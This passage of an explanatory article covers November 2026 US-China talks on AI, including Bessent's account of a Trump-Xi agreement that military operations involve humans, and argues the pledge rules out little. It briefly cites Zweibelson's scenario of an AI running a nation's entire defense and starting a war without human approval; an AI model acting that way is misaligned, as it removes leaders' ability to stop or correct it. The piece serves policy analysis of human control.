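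By November 17, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries would also share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

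Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

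Even if both governments keep the promise as Bessent described it, it rules out very little. It would allow the strike on the school at Minab, which people approved, and Russia's V2U drones, which someone decides to launch. It would rule out the handover in Zweibelson's scenario, where an AI runs a country's whole defense and can start a war without human approval. A direct line would be of little use after such a handover, because it helps only while leaders can still order their own systems to stop.

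Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that he agreed with Trump and Xi, but that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. The scenarios in the table don't fill that gap, because they concern superintelligence or the chips needed to build it. A scenario that did might begin with an outdated record, like the one at Minab, of a building on the Chinese coast. It would then have to cover how soon the Americans could discover the mistake and whether Beijing would believe them.
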